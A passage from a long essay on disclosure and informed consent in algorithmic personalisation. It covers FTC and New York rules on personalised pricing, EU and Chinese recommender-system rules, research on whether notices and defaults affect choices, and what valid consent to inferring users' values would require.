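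People usually have this expectation in shops and on retailers' websites, but not when they buy insurance, where the premium depends on the buyer, or take a ride that costs more because the neighbourhood is busy.

The FTC thinks that calling a price "specially selected" would probably mislead people, because it leaves out the basis for the price and the data used to set it. It gives an example of a notice that would probably be good enough, in which the retailer explains that it estimated the shopper's willingness to pay from their earlier purchases through the same account. That would tell people both that the retailer learns from their behaviour and what it is trying to find out.

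Disclosing which personal data an algorithm used to set a price can matter more than disclosing that it used personal data at all. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation in which a television cost $499 in Target's app when the shopper was inside a store and $599 in the store's car park. A shopper in the car park could save $100 by walking in and checking again. She can work that out if the notice mentions her location, but not if she reads only that an algorithm used her personal data.

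#### Why it matters that buyers don't know

Congress hasn't given the FTC the power to ban personalised pricing outright. The agency relies instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair practices.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they do. The FTC argues that not telling buyers a price is personalised can meet this test. Buyers who don't know can't avoid a higher price by browsing privately, going to a retailer that charges everyone the same, or not buying at all. A false impression of why they were offered a price can have the same effect. Someone who thinks she is getting a discount for loyal customers has no reason to look elsewhere, even if the retailer has raised the price because of data about her income.

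A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Paying more because of personalised pricing can be a substantial injury, and it is hard to avoid when the practice is concealed. The FTC adds that any benefits of personalised pricing might not depend on hiding it.

By this argument, a retailer that has given a full explanation can say that the buyer could have avoided the higher price. That would be a poor excuse in some of the FTC's own examples, such as a ride company that charges more for a trip to a medical facility because its data suggest a life-threatening emergency. A passenger who read a perfect notice would still have to get there. In a footnote, the FTC declines for now to say whether some personalised prices are unfair even when the business discloses everything.

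The same ignorance can also make pricing software's estimates wrong. Suppose half of a shop's customers care a lot about price. If customers know that the shop personalises prices, 80% of those who care check a competitor, compared with 20% of the others. The chance that someone who doesn't check cares a lot about price is (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 20%. But if nobody knows, perhaps only 20% of each group checks, and the chance stays at 50%. Software that applied the 20% figure to these customers would treat their trust in the shop as a lack of concern about price, and might charge them more as a result.

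#### How industry and consumer groups responded

Trevor Wagener is chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. In CCIA's *The FTC’s Personalized Pricing Disclosures Would Cost Consumers Their Discounts* (2026), he argues that notices about personalised pricing would scare people away from offers that benefit them. He imagines a diner that has to print a warning about data analysis next to its discount for older customers. He writes that most personalised prices in American retail are discounts, and that these discounts matter most to people with low incomes. He cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which more than 60% of customers got a price below the most profitable single price the company could have charged.

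The diner isn't a very good comparison, because customers already know about discounts for older people, while the FTC's proposal applies where customers expect one price. The FTC also cites Dubé and Misra, but to make the point that some customers gain while others lose. It concludes from the limited research available that buyers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated.

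Wagener's better evidence is an experiment by Kim, Barasz and John, in which people's intention to buy fell by about a quarter when they learned that an offer was based on their browsing on another website. Wagener infers that about one in four consumers would reject a discount to their own detriment, but the fall could also mean that many people became slightly less keen. The experiment does show that a notice can change how people respond to an offer for the same product. According to Wagener's summary, transparency backfired when it revealed something the company had inferred about people rather than something they had told it. Someone who refuses an offer after such a notice may therefore be reacting more to the inference than to the product.

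NetChoice, another trade group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026) quotes the group's objection that the agency lacks evidence of "a widespread problem". The FTC accepts that nobody has a good idea how common personalised pricing is.

Consumer groups mostly supported the proposal but wanted more. Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) describes a joint comment arguing that disclosure alone is sometimes not enough, such as for a ride to a medical facility. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* calls for limits on how businesses use personal data and more consumer control. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined other groups in urging the FTC to treat the practice itself as unfair.

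The FTC does not appear to have finalised the statement by early December 2026. Even a final version wouldn't be binding, and the agency would still have to prove in each case that a business had broken an existing law. On 28 October, the FTC (2026) also ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information about personalised pricing.

### New York's move from a notice to a ban

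New York's law took effect on 10 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). It requires businesses to put the exact words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" near a personalised price.

The law exempts insurers, many financial companies and prices below what a subscriber's contract specifies. It also excludes location data that a taxi or ride company uses only to calculate a fare from distance and time. If the state's attorney general suspects a violation, they first send the business a letter giving it time to fix the problem. If the business doesn't, a court can order it to stop and impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, without proof that anyone lost money.

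The required sentence is short enough to read in a shop, but it doesn't specify which data the business used or whether the price went up or down. The shopper in the car park would learn that the business had used data to set the price, but not how to respond.

New York's One Fair Price Act would replace the duty to disclose personalized pricing with a ban, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The bill would still allow loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such as teachers (Godoy, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*, 2026). It passed the legislature in June 2026 but needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature to become law.

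New York City went further in November, when its council voted 44 to 5 for its own ban. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, as saying that eight million fewer people would have to guess whether their searches affected the price. Unlike a notice, which people must see and be able to act on, a ban can spare them that guesswork even if they never hear about it.

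American disclosure laws make companies say something, so they also have to respect the constitutional protection of free speech. New York's pricing law survived the National Retail Federation's free-speech challenge, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). But in November 2026, Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that AI answers might be inaccurate. She objected that it would also have covered artistic content that nobody takes as fact, according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). A statement about how a business set one price is easier to defend than a general warning on everything an AI produces.

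### Feeds and chatbots in the EU and China

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Under Article 27, all but small online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The woman who lingers over a colleague's holiday photos could learn from this explanation that viewing time affects her feed. But the law lets the platform put it in the terms and conditions, where she is unlikely to look.

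Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, in addition to an explanation. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The first of these platforms had to comply from August 2023. The article doesn't require platforms to make this version the default.

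That leaves platforms some room to make the alternative inconvenient. Facebook and Instagram, for example, had been putting people back on the profiled feed after they chose another one. In October 2025, after a complaint by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to keep the feed people had chosen.

The EU's AI Act has a simpler requirement. Under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that use AI to recognise people's emotions must also inform those exposed to it. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. They probably add little for the woman with the photos, since her feed doesn't converse with her. They probably also add little for most chatbot users, who already know they are using an AI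 but may not know that it stores notes on them.

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation have been in force since 1 March 2022. Providers must tell users prominently that they use recommendation algorithms, and must publish the algorithms' basic principles, purpose and main workings. Users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations, and to select or delete the tags that describe them. The tags are a useful form of disclosure because they show people what the system has concluded about them. The rules also prohibit unreasonable price differences based on consumers' preferences and habits.

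The value of an option to turn personalisation off depends on the feed that replaces it. Three of the Chinese users whom Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed turned personalisation back on. This shows that they preferred the personalised feed to that particular alternative, but it doesn't show that they wanted to be profiled.

### Do people read what companies tell them?

A notice can affect a decision only if people see it, read it, understand it and can act on it. The share of people it can help shrinks at each step. If 60% of shoppers see a notice, half of those read it, half of those understand it and half of those have a practical alternative, it can help 7.5% of shoppers.

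People tend to skip or skim long disclosure documents. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 university students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network, and 74% chose a quick sign-up that let them skip the privacy policy. The policy would have taken about half an hour to read at a normal speed, but those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All the students then saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

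The researchers had hidden clauses in these documents that allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed these clauses.

Records of real shoppers suggest that people are no more careful about reading terms when money is involved. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen followed 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to read much.

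These studies suggest that many users will overlook the explanation required by Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, which allows platforms to put it in this kind of document. The studies are weaker evidence about a single sentence next to a price, but people overlook short notices too. About half the people who used an advertising chatbot built by Tang, Sun and colleagues missed its "sponsored" notice.

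### Choices after people learn about a default

Some experiments avoid the problem of unread notices by making sure people get the information before they choose. Many involve defaults, the options that apply if a person does nothing. Defaults are a good test because it is easy to explain what they are and how they might affect someone.

*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) studied defaults in advance directives, documents in which people say what medical care they want if they become too ill to decide. Participants filled in a hypothetical directive whose preselected answers favoured either prolonging life or comfort. Some participants learned about the defaults beforehand. Others learned about them afterwards and could then revise their answers. The defaults still affected what people chose, even though the decision was serious and changing an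 answer was easy.

The same thing happened in a laboratory experiment with real money, reported in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018). Participants decided how much to contribute to reducing carbon emissions, and they gave more when an amount was preselected. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, others its purpose, and others both. None of these explanations significantly weakened the effect.

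Such results often reassure people who want to use nudges, because they suggest that a default can work even when it is disclosed. They are less reassuring for anyone who hopes to learn what people value from their choices, because people's answers might still depend on which option was preselected, even after they were told about the default.

People may keep a default they know about because they don't want to bother changing it, because they take it as advice from someone who knows more, or because they have no firm view and the ticked box is enough to determine their choice. An explanation doesn't remove any of these reasons, and it could make people more likely to take the default as advice if the person who chose it seems honest.

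Prompting people to spell out their preferences before choosing may work better than disclosure. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that this prompt reduced the effect of defaults on people's choices. Disclosure didn't stop defaults from affecting choices, partly because people had trouble seeing how a default shaped their own thinking.

### When an adviser admits to a bias

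Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this using jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held, earning more for accurate guesses. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and sent each estimator a suggestion.

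Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. In one version of the experiment, the estimators learned about this conflict.

| How the adviser earned money | Average suggestion | Average guess by the estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
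| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

The estimators did discount the suggestions more with disclosure, guessing $6.02 below them instead of $3.35. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, which more than offset the extra $2.67 discount, so the average guess rose by $1.33.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher suggestions. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the estimator to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about giving biased advice once the estimator has been warned.

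It isn't clear how far this applies to software, which can't feel guilt. But the people who decide how hard the software promotes a product can, and they might feel entitled to promote it more once they have added a label. The experiment with sponsored books couldn't detect this, because the researchers fixed the chatbot's instructions before adding the labels. Tests that hold the software constant may therefore make disclosure look safer than it would be in a market where companies can respond to it.

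### Labels that people believe

AI labels can fail to make a message less persuasive even when people notice and believe them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

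The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

People may have considered the information and still judged the arguments on their merits, since a good argument about student athletes is no worse because a machine wrote it. Disclosing who wrote something also differs from disclosing a motive. The labels on the sponsored books disclosed a commercial motive and helped slightly, but the warnings about the biased writing assistant didn't help, so even disclosing a bias isn't reliably useful.

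These experiments give little reason to expect that a general notice such as "this feed uses AI" would change what people choose. A notice about a specific motive or use of data seems more promising, but companies also have the most reason to resist that kind.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandating disclosure is a mistake. In the article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that it rarely helps people make better decisions, in fields from medicine to mortgages.

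Part of their argument is that there would be too many notices even if each were short enough to absorb. Someone who read every notice about loans, medicines, privacy and software would have little time for anything else. Each lawmaker considers one problem and adds one notice, without counting the ones people already get. Skipping notices is therefore often sensible.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simpler notices don't solve this because the underlying decisions are complicated. A notice short enough to read leaves out what people need, as New York's sentence about prices does. One that includes the basis and the types of data, as the FTC proposes, is more useful to the few who finish it. Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton later tested simpler notices in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), showing people privacy notices in different formats, including one like a warning label,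 before asking for very personal information. The simpler formats had little or no effect on what people understood or how much they revealed.

They also think disclosure does harm. Lawmakers like it because it seems to help everyone and costs the government almost nothing, so it can take the place of rules that would work better. It can also favour educated people, who are better able to use the information, while everyone pays for it. They think that for many decisions, people need expert advice more than additional facts.

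#### Replies

A notice may work even if only a minority of people read it carefully. If enough shoppers compare terms, sellers have to improve theirs to keep those customers, and everyone else benefits. Bakos and colleagues doubted that one or two readers in every thousand shoppers could have this effect. Personalised pricing weakens the effect further, because a shop that can recognise careful shoppers can offer the good price only to them.

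Defenders also point out that notices can change what companies do, even if customers never read them. When the United States began requiring trans fats on food labels in 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman argue in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014) that these effects are often larger than the effects on consumers. In one of the FTC's examples, a retailer charges families with several children more for milk. If the retailer had to disclose this, it might stop.

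Researchers have disputed one of the best-known examples. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% after restaurants in Los Angeles had to display hygiene grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that better data didn't support this result. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and illness also fell afterwards in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

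Richard Craswell, another law professor, objects to judging all disclosure by whether it improves individual decisions. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013), he argues that disclosure can also give sellers a reason to offer better products, and a law could do this without helping people choose among existing ones, or the reverse.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem to be right that disclosure fails when it comes in long documents that nobody opens. Their critics have a good case for public, specific disclosures that journalists, regulators and competitors can use. But if a notice works mainly by changing what companies do, it protects customers without informing them. For example, a retailer may stop charging large families more for milk, and its customers may still believe that everyone has always paid the same.

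### What a learner can conclude from a disclosed default

Suppose a platform randomly gives half of its new users a personalised feed and the other half a chronological one. Everyone reads a notice explaining which feed they have, why the platform might prefer it and how to switch. 60% of those who start with the chronological feed keep it, and 30% of those who start with the personalised feed switch to the chronological one.

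All of these people know about the default, but their choices still depend on it. With β at 1, a learner using the noisy-choice model would infer from the first group alone that people value the chronological feed more than the personalised one, by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. From the second group alone, it would infer that they value the personalised feed more, by ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what a learner can get from such data. It has to assume that nobody rejects a feed just because it is the default. The 30% who switch to the chronological feed would then also have kept it if they had started with it. Similarly, the 40% who leave the chronological feed would have kept the personalised one. The remaining 30% keep whatever they get:

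| Type of user | Share |
|---|---|
| Chooses the chronological feed either way | 30% |
| Chooses the personalised feed either way | 40% |
| Keeps the default | 30% |

Among the 70% of people whose choice doesn't depend on the default, about 43% prefer the chronological feed. The other 30% follow the default, so Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous-choice criterion, applied here to a population, gives no ranking for them. The data don't show which feed they prefer, or whether they prefer either.

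The platform sees each person with only one default, so it can't be sure which type a particular user is. Half of those who keep the chronological feed would have chosen it under either default, and 57% of those who keep the personalised feed would have chosen that one under either default. Those who switch must have a preference that doesn't depend on the default, so a learner should treat switching as much stronger evidence of preference than staying, even when everyone has read the notice.

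On the large platforms that Article 38 covers, most people may never leave the profiled feed they got by default. The notice would rule out that they stayed because they didn't know about the alternative, but it wouldn't show whether they like the profiled feed, trust the company's judgement or just haven't thought about it. The notice alone therefore wouldn't support a company's claim that its users had made an informed choice. The platform could find out more by asking new users to write down what they want a feed to do for them and then choose between the two feeds, with neither preselected.

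## What valid consent to value inference would require

Someone who writes down what they want from a feed and then picks the personalised one has made a fairly well-informed choice, but they haven't necessarily agreed to let the company work out what they care about, such as their politics or religion. That takes consent, meaning permission for something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, people consent to an act under a certain description. A patient who lets a doctor touch him for a cancer examination hasn't agreed to the same touch for any other reason.

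Suppose Daniel reads books on an app that records which pages he reads and when. He agreed to the recording so that the app could keep his place when he moves from his phone to his tablet. From the same records, the company could infer that he is losing his religious faith, recommend books on that basis and gradually weaken his faith further.

### The elements of informed consent

Medical ethics has the most developed theory of consent. Writers on the subject often list five elements:

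- **Disclosure:** the person receives the relevant information.
- **Understanding:** they grasp it.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody else controls their decision.
- **Competence:** they are able to understand and decide.
- **Authorization:** they actually give permission.

The American bioethicists Beauchamp and Faden argue in a 1995 encyclopedia entry, *Informed Consent*, that people often mistake disclosure for the whole of consent. In a 1982 survey, only 26% of American doctors said that informed consent involved the patient giving permission or agreeing. Most seemed to think it meant explaining the treatment. A company makes the same mistake if it publishes a privacy policy and treats everyone who keeps using its product as having agreed.

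Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, distinguish two senses of the term. In the first, autonomous authorization, a person intentionally gives permission, understands what they are permitting, and is not controlled by anyone else. The second, effective consent, is whatever an institution's rules accept as consent. A thoughtful 15-year-old may autonomously authorize something and still be too young for the consent to count legally. An adult who clicks "Accept" to get rid of a banner may give effective consent without authorizing anything, because they don't realise they are giving permission.

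People can give valid consent without knowing everything, but they usually must understand what is material. Under one legal standard, information is material if a reasonable person would want to know it. A more demanding standard covers whatever this particular person would want to know. The second standard is awkward for value inference, because the company would have to learn what matters to Daniel before asking his permission to learn it.

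### The legal standard in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the law, explains these conditions in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) and in a short summary, *Consent under GDPR* (2026). Companies must ask for consent to each purpose separately, and "improving user experience" is too vague to count as a purpose. Neither scrolling down a page nor leaving a pre-ticked box ticked counts as consent.

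Before asking for consent, a company has to say who it is, what it wants the data for, which types of data it will use and that people can withdraw their consent. Where relevant, it must also explain automated decisions and the risks of sending data abroad. This minimum list doesn't include the conclusions the company expects to draw, although the EDPB says people sometimes need more information.

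The law is stricter about sensitive subjects such as religion and health, where a company that relies on consent needs an express statement from the person. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data that reveals sensitive information indirectly, so the inference about Daniel's faith would probably need his explicit consent. An inference that he cares more about his career than his family probably wouldn't, though he might mind it just as much.

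Consent is also only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company may be able to rely on another, such as its own legitimate interest, in which case it doesn't need permission.

### Why agreeing to collection isn't enough

Daniel's app could do four different things to him, and each would need its own permission:

| Act | What Daniel would have to understand | What he should be able to do if he refuses |
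|---|---|---|
| Collecting his behaviour | The app records which pages he reads and when | Read his books, but find his own place on a new device |
| Inferring his values | The company uses these records to estimate what he believes and cares about, including his religion | Keep his place without a profile |
| Selecting options by the result | The estimate affects which books he sees and which he doesn't | Browse a list that ignores the estimate |
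| Influencing him | The selection may change what he believes, and in which direction | Get recommendations without any attempt to change his beliefs |

Daniel's agreement to collection covers only his bookmarks. They record what he did, but an inference from them could reveal something he has told nobody. He might also accept the inference but refuse to let the company choose his books. For example, he might enjoy a yearly summary of his reading but want to pick the books himself. And he could welcome books that suit his doubts without wanting the company to deepen them.

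The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the competence people need for valid consent may depend on what they are agreeing to. A 14-year-old can probably decide about bookmarks but may be less able to judge an attempt to change their religious beliefs. The GDPR instead sets a single age for consent to online services, which is 16 by default, though countries may lower it to as low as 13.

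Influence is the hardest act to consent to, because people may be unable to imagine the result. Daniel can't fully know in advance what life without his faith would be like. Philosophers call such changes transformative experiences, and some argue that consent to one can be valid if the person knows how little they understand and goes ahead anyway. Someone who asks an app to challenge their beliefs could consent in this way, but Daniel can't, because he has no idea that the app might be affecting his. Asking for his approval afterwards wouldn't solve this, since he might give it only because the app had changed him.

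European law requires separate consent for different purposes more than for different acts. In one of the EDPB's examples, a cable network has subscribers' consent to suggest films based on what they watch. It needs new consent to let other companies target advertising at them based on the same viewing habits. But one consent can cover several operations that serve the same purpose, so a single request about book recommendations might cover collecting data, drawing inferences from it and selecting books. That seems acceptable if the request describes the inference. If it mentions only "reading activity" and "recommendations", Daniel could accept it without learning that the company will estimate his religious beliefs.

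### Permission doesn't bring accuracy

Consent can make an inference permissible, but it doesn't necessarily make the inference more accurate, even though people who have agreed know what is going on.

Maria, a theology student, uses the same app. She reads a clear explanation of all four acts and agrees to them. Then she reads several books by atheists for a seminar. Suppose 10% of the app's religious readers are losing their faith, 60% of them read such books, and 20% of the other religious readers do too. The chance that Maria is losing her faith is then (0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 25%. Her consent doesn't change these numbers, so if the company concludes that she is losing her faith, it will probably be wrong even though she agreed to the inference.

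Daniel's case is the reverse. The company is right about him, but he never agreed to the inference and hasn't told his wife. Being right doesn't give the company permission, and it arguably makes the intrusion worse, since a wrong guess wouldn't have exposed his secret.

Asking for consent can still improve accuracy indirectly. Once Maria knows about the profile, the company can openly ask why she is reading these books, and her answer would greatly improve its estimate.

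### Objections to relying on consent

#### Nobody can foresee the inferences

*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) argues that companies can't give proper notice in advance, because much of the value of data lies in uses nobody has thought of yet.

AI has probably made this problem worse. Callie Schroeder of EPIC told *Time* in November 2026 that people would need a lot of time and labour to process so much data, whereas AI can sort through it very fast. A company can therefore search old reading records for things it would never have paid staff to look for.

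The usual reply is that patients also consent to things with unknown effects. Most people think that volunteers can validly agree to a trial of a new drug even though it may have undiscovered side effects. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything that the other party ought to disclose. But the person must understand what they are authorizing, as *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* stresses. A trial volunteer knows that they will take a certain drug for a certain time, while someone who agrees to "any inference from your data" knows nothing comparable about what they are authorizing.

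The objection therefore seems right about open-ended permissions. It is weaker when Daniel permits a named kind of inference, such as estimating which genres he likes, and the company has to ask again before it estimates anything else.

#### People can't manage so many requests

Asking separately about each act would mean 200 requests for someone with 50 apps. The law professor Daniel Solove thinks this makes real consent impractical. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he writes that people tire of requests and consider each one less carefully. On his blog, TeachPrivacy, he adds that many privacy harms come from combining data that different companies gathered over time, so people who judge each request separately will miss them.

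Solove doesn't want to abandon consent, though. Some people gladly exchange their data for discounts, and a government that decided everything for them would take that choice away. Solove (2012), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, had already pointed out that paternalistic rules deny people choice even more directly than poor consent does. In 2024 he proposed that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky" and let it authorize only limited uses of data. Companies would have four duties:

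- to obtain consent appropriately
- not to thwart people's reasonable expectations
- to be loyal to them
- not to expose them to unreasonable risk

Under these duties, Daniel's click might allow the app to recommend more crime novels to him, but probably not to secretly estimate his faith, which he had no reason to expect from a bookmarking feature.

Corren, another legal scholar, suggests that regulators count the burden of consent requests on individuals as they count the burden of regulation on companies. That would give regulators a reason to drop requests about trivial matters. Refusing could also be much simpler than agreeing, because consent has to be specific to be valid, while a person can refuse all value inference at once. A single phone setting could pass that refusal on to every app.

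#### Other people's data can reveal those who refuse

Barocas and Nissenbaum's best example is the American retailer Target, whose analysts examined what customers on its baby-shower registry had bought, then searched other customers' records for similar purchases to identify women who were probably pregnant. Staab, Stalla-Bourdillon and Carmichael (2016) say the pregnancy score used 25 products, including unscented lotion. They also note a doubt about whether the published story accounted for customers who got baby coupons but weren't pregnant.

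The retailer Target used information that a small group of people had shared about themselves to make guesses about everyone else. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". As the people who consent become more representative, a company has less need for anyone else's consent to make such guesses.

But Target could guess about a particular woman only by applying its rule to her own purchases. If a shop needed permission to infer things from purchases, as well as to record them, her refusal would still protect her. This is a good reason to require separate consent for inference. That requirement gives less protection when the rule uses facts that are easy to observe, such as where someone lives or who their friends are.

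People who refuse profiling may also differ from those who agree to it. In the earlier example, 10% of the religious readers are losing their faith. Suppose that 30% of those losing their faith agree to profiling, compared with 70% of the others. Then only 4.5% of the readers who agree are losing their faith (0.03/(0.03 + 0.63) = 0.045), compared with 21% of those who refuse. A company that generalized from the readers who agreed would badly underestimate doubt. If it knew about the difference, it could instead treat a refusal as a sign of doubt, which would partly defeat the purpose of refusing.

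#### Refusing may cost people access

Consent isn't voluntary if someone threatens to make the person seriously worse off than they are or should be. If Daniel's app locked the books he had already bought until he agreed to profiling, his agreement wouldn't be valid consent. The case of a new customer who has to accept profiling to join is less clear. They lose nothing they already have by refusing, but if all their friends use the service, refusing may not be a realistic option.

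The EDPB takes a fairly strict view of consent. People must be able to use a photo-editing app without agreeing to location tracking or targeted advertising, since editing photos requires neither. A company can't justify requiring consent by pointing to a competitor that asks for less. People who withdraw consent may still lose the benefit that depended on the data. For example, the EDPB sees no penalty when a shopper withdraws consent to personalised discounts and gets the shop's general discounts again. But if an app stops working properly when a user turns off optional movement tracking, the consent was never valid.

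If Daniel refuses the inference, he may lose recommendations tailored to his values, but he should keep his books, his bookmarks and an ordinary list of titles.

#### A trained model is hard to withdraw from

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Once someone withdraws, the company has to stop using their data on the basis of that consent, and it has to delete the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. It can't switch to a different ground without telling the person. Whatever it lawfully did before the withdrawal remains lawful.

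This is simple enough for a reading log. It is much harder for a model trained on millions of logs, because training adjusts the same set of numbers in response to everyone's data. Deleting Daniel's log doesn't reverse the adjustments it caused. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without his data, which can be very expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each. With 20 parts, the company would have to retrain only the one model trained on Daniel's data. The separate models can be less accurate than one trained on everything.

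Daniel probably cares more about his own profile than about his tiny contribution to a model. The company can delete its estimate of his faith and stop making new ones without retraining anything. It can also stop selecting books for him. But it can't reverse the influence it has already had on him, so it needs to take more care when it first asks for permission to influence someone.

### A right to reasonable inferences

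Most of these objections arise because consent leaves individuals to protect themselves. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), would give companies more of that responsibility. They argue that European law gives people some control over the data that systems use but very little over the conclusions they produce. People have weaker rights to see, correct or delete inferences than other personal data, and companies can resist such requests by citing trade secrets.

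Their proposal covers high-risk inferences. These include inferences that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, and ones that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to justify three things. For Daniel's app, they would be:

1. **The data:** why is it acceptable to use someone's reading history to infer their religious beliefs?
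2. **The purpose:** why does the company need to know about his beliefs to recommend books, and is that an acceptable use?
3. **The reliability:** are the data and methods accurate enough?

People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. Maria would have a strong case, because the evidence gave only a 25% chance that the conclusion about her was true.

This approach has advantages over consent. It works even if nobody reads anything, and it could protect people whom a company profiles using patterns found in other people's data. It also resembles medical research, where, as Barocas and Nissenbaum point out, experts review the risks of a study before anyone sees a consent form.

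But a reasonable inference can still be unwelcome. The company might show that its estimate of Daniel's faith is accurate and helps it recommend books he enjoys, and he might still not want it to infer his faith. The right would work best alongside consent, so that companies could ask to make only the inferences they can justify, and each person could still refuse.

### When full information would change the behaviour

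Valid consent requires people to know what a company is doing, but people who know may behave differently, as users of the experimental music player did. If Daniel learns that the app draws conclusions about his faith from what he reads, he may start buying paper copies of sceptical books. The company would then have his informed consent, but its record of his reading would be misleading.

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since some experiments fail if participants know their purpose. One solution is to get general consent while withholding the details. Since 2018, American research rules have allowed a simplified procedure for some harmless experiments involving deception, provided that participants agree to take part after being told that they may not know the study's nature or purpose, or may be misled about it.

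Debriefing means explaining the study to participants afterwards. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain any deception by the end of data collection and to let participants withdraw their data. It also forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

| Approach | Does it give permission in advance? | Does it preserve ordinary behaviour? |
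|---|---|---|
| Full information beforehand | Yes | Often not |
| General consent, details withheld | Yes, within the limits people accepted | Mostly, if they don't know what to look out for |
| Debriefing only | No | Yes |
| Debriefing and a right to withdraw data | No, but people can stop further use | Yes, but the remaining data may be unrepresentative |

A reading app could combine general consent with both safeguards. It might ask for volunteers and tell them that it will study their reading for one unannounced week in the next six months. It would also tell them that the study may concern personal beliefs, that no other company will see the results, and that afterwards it will explain everything and delete the data of anyone who objects. Some volunteers would be more careful about what they read for the first few days, but few would stay careful for six months. People with something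 to hide would probably not volunteer, so the results might not apply to them.

#### Facebook's emotion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook ran a week-long experiment on 689,003 users. It hid a share of the posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of the posts containing negative words from others. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) found in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. The effect of hiding negative posts was similarly small.

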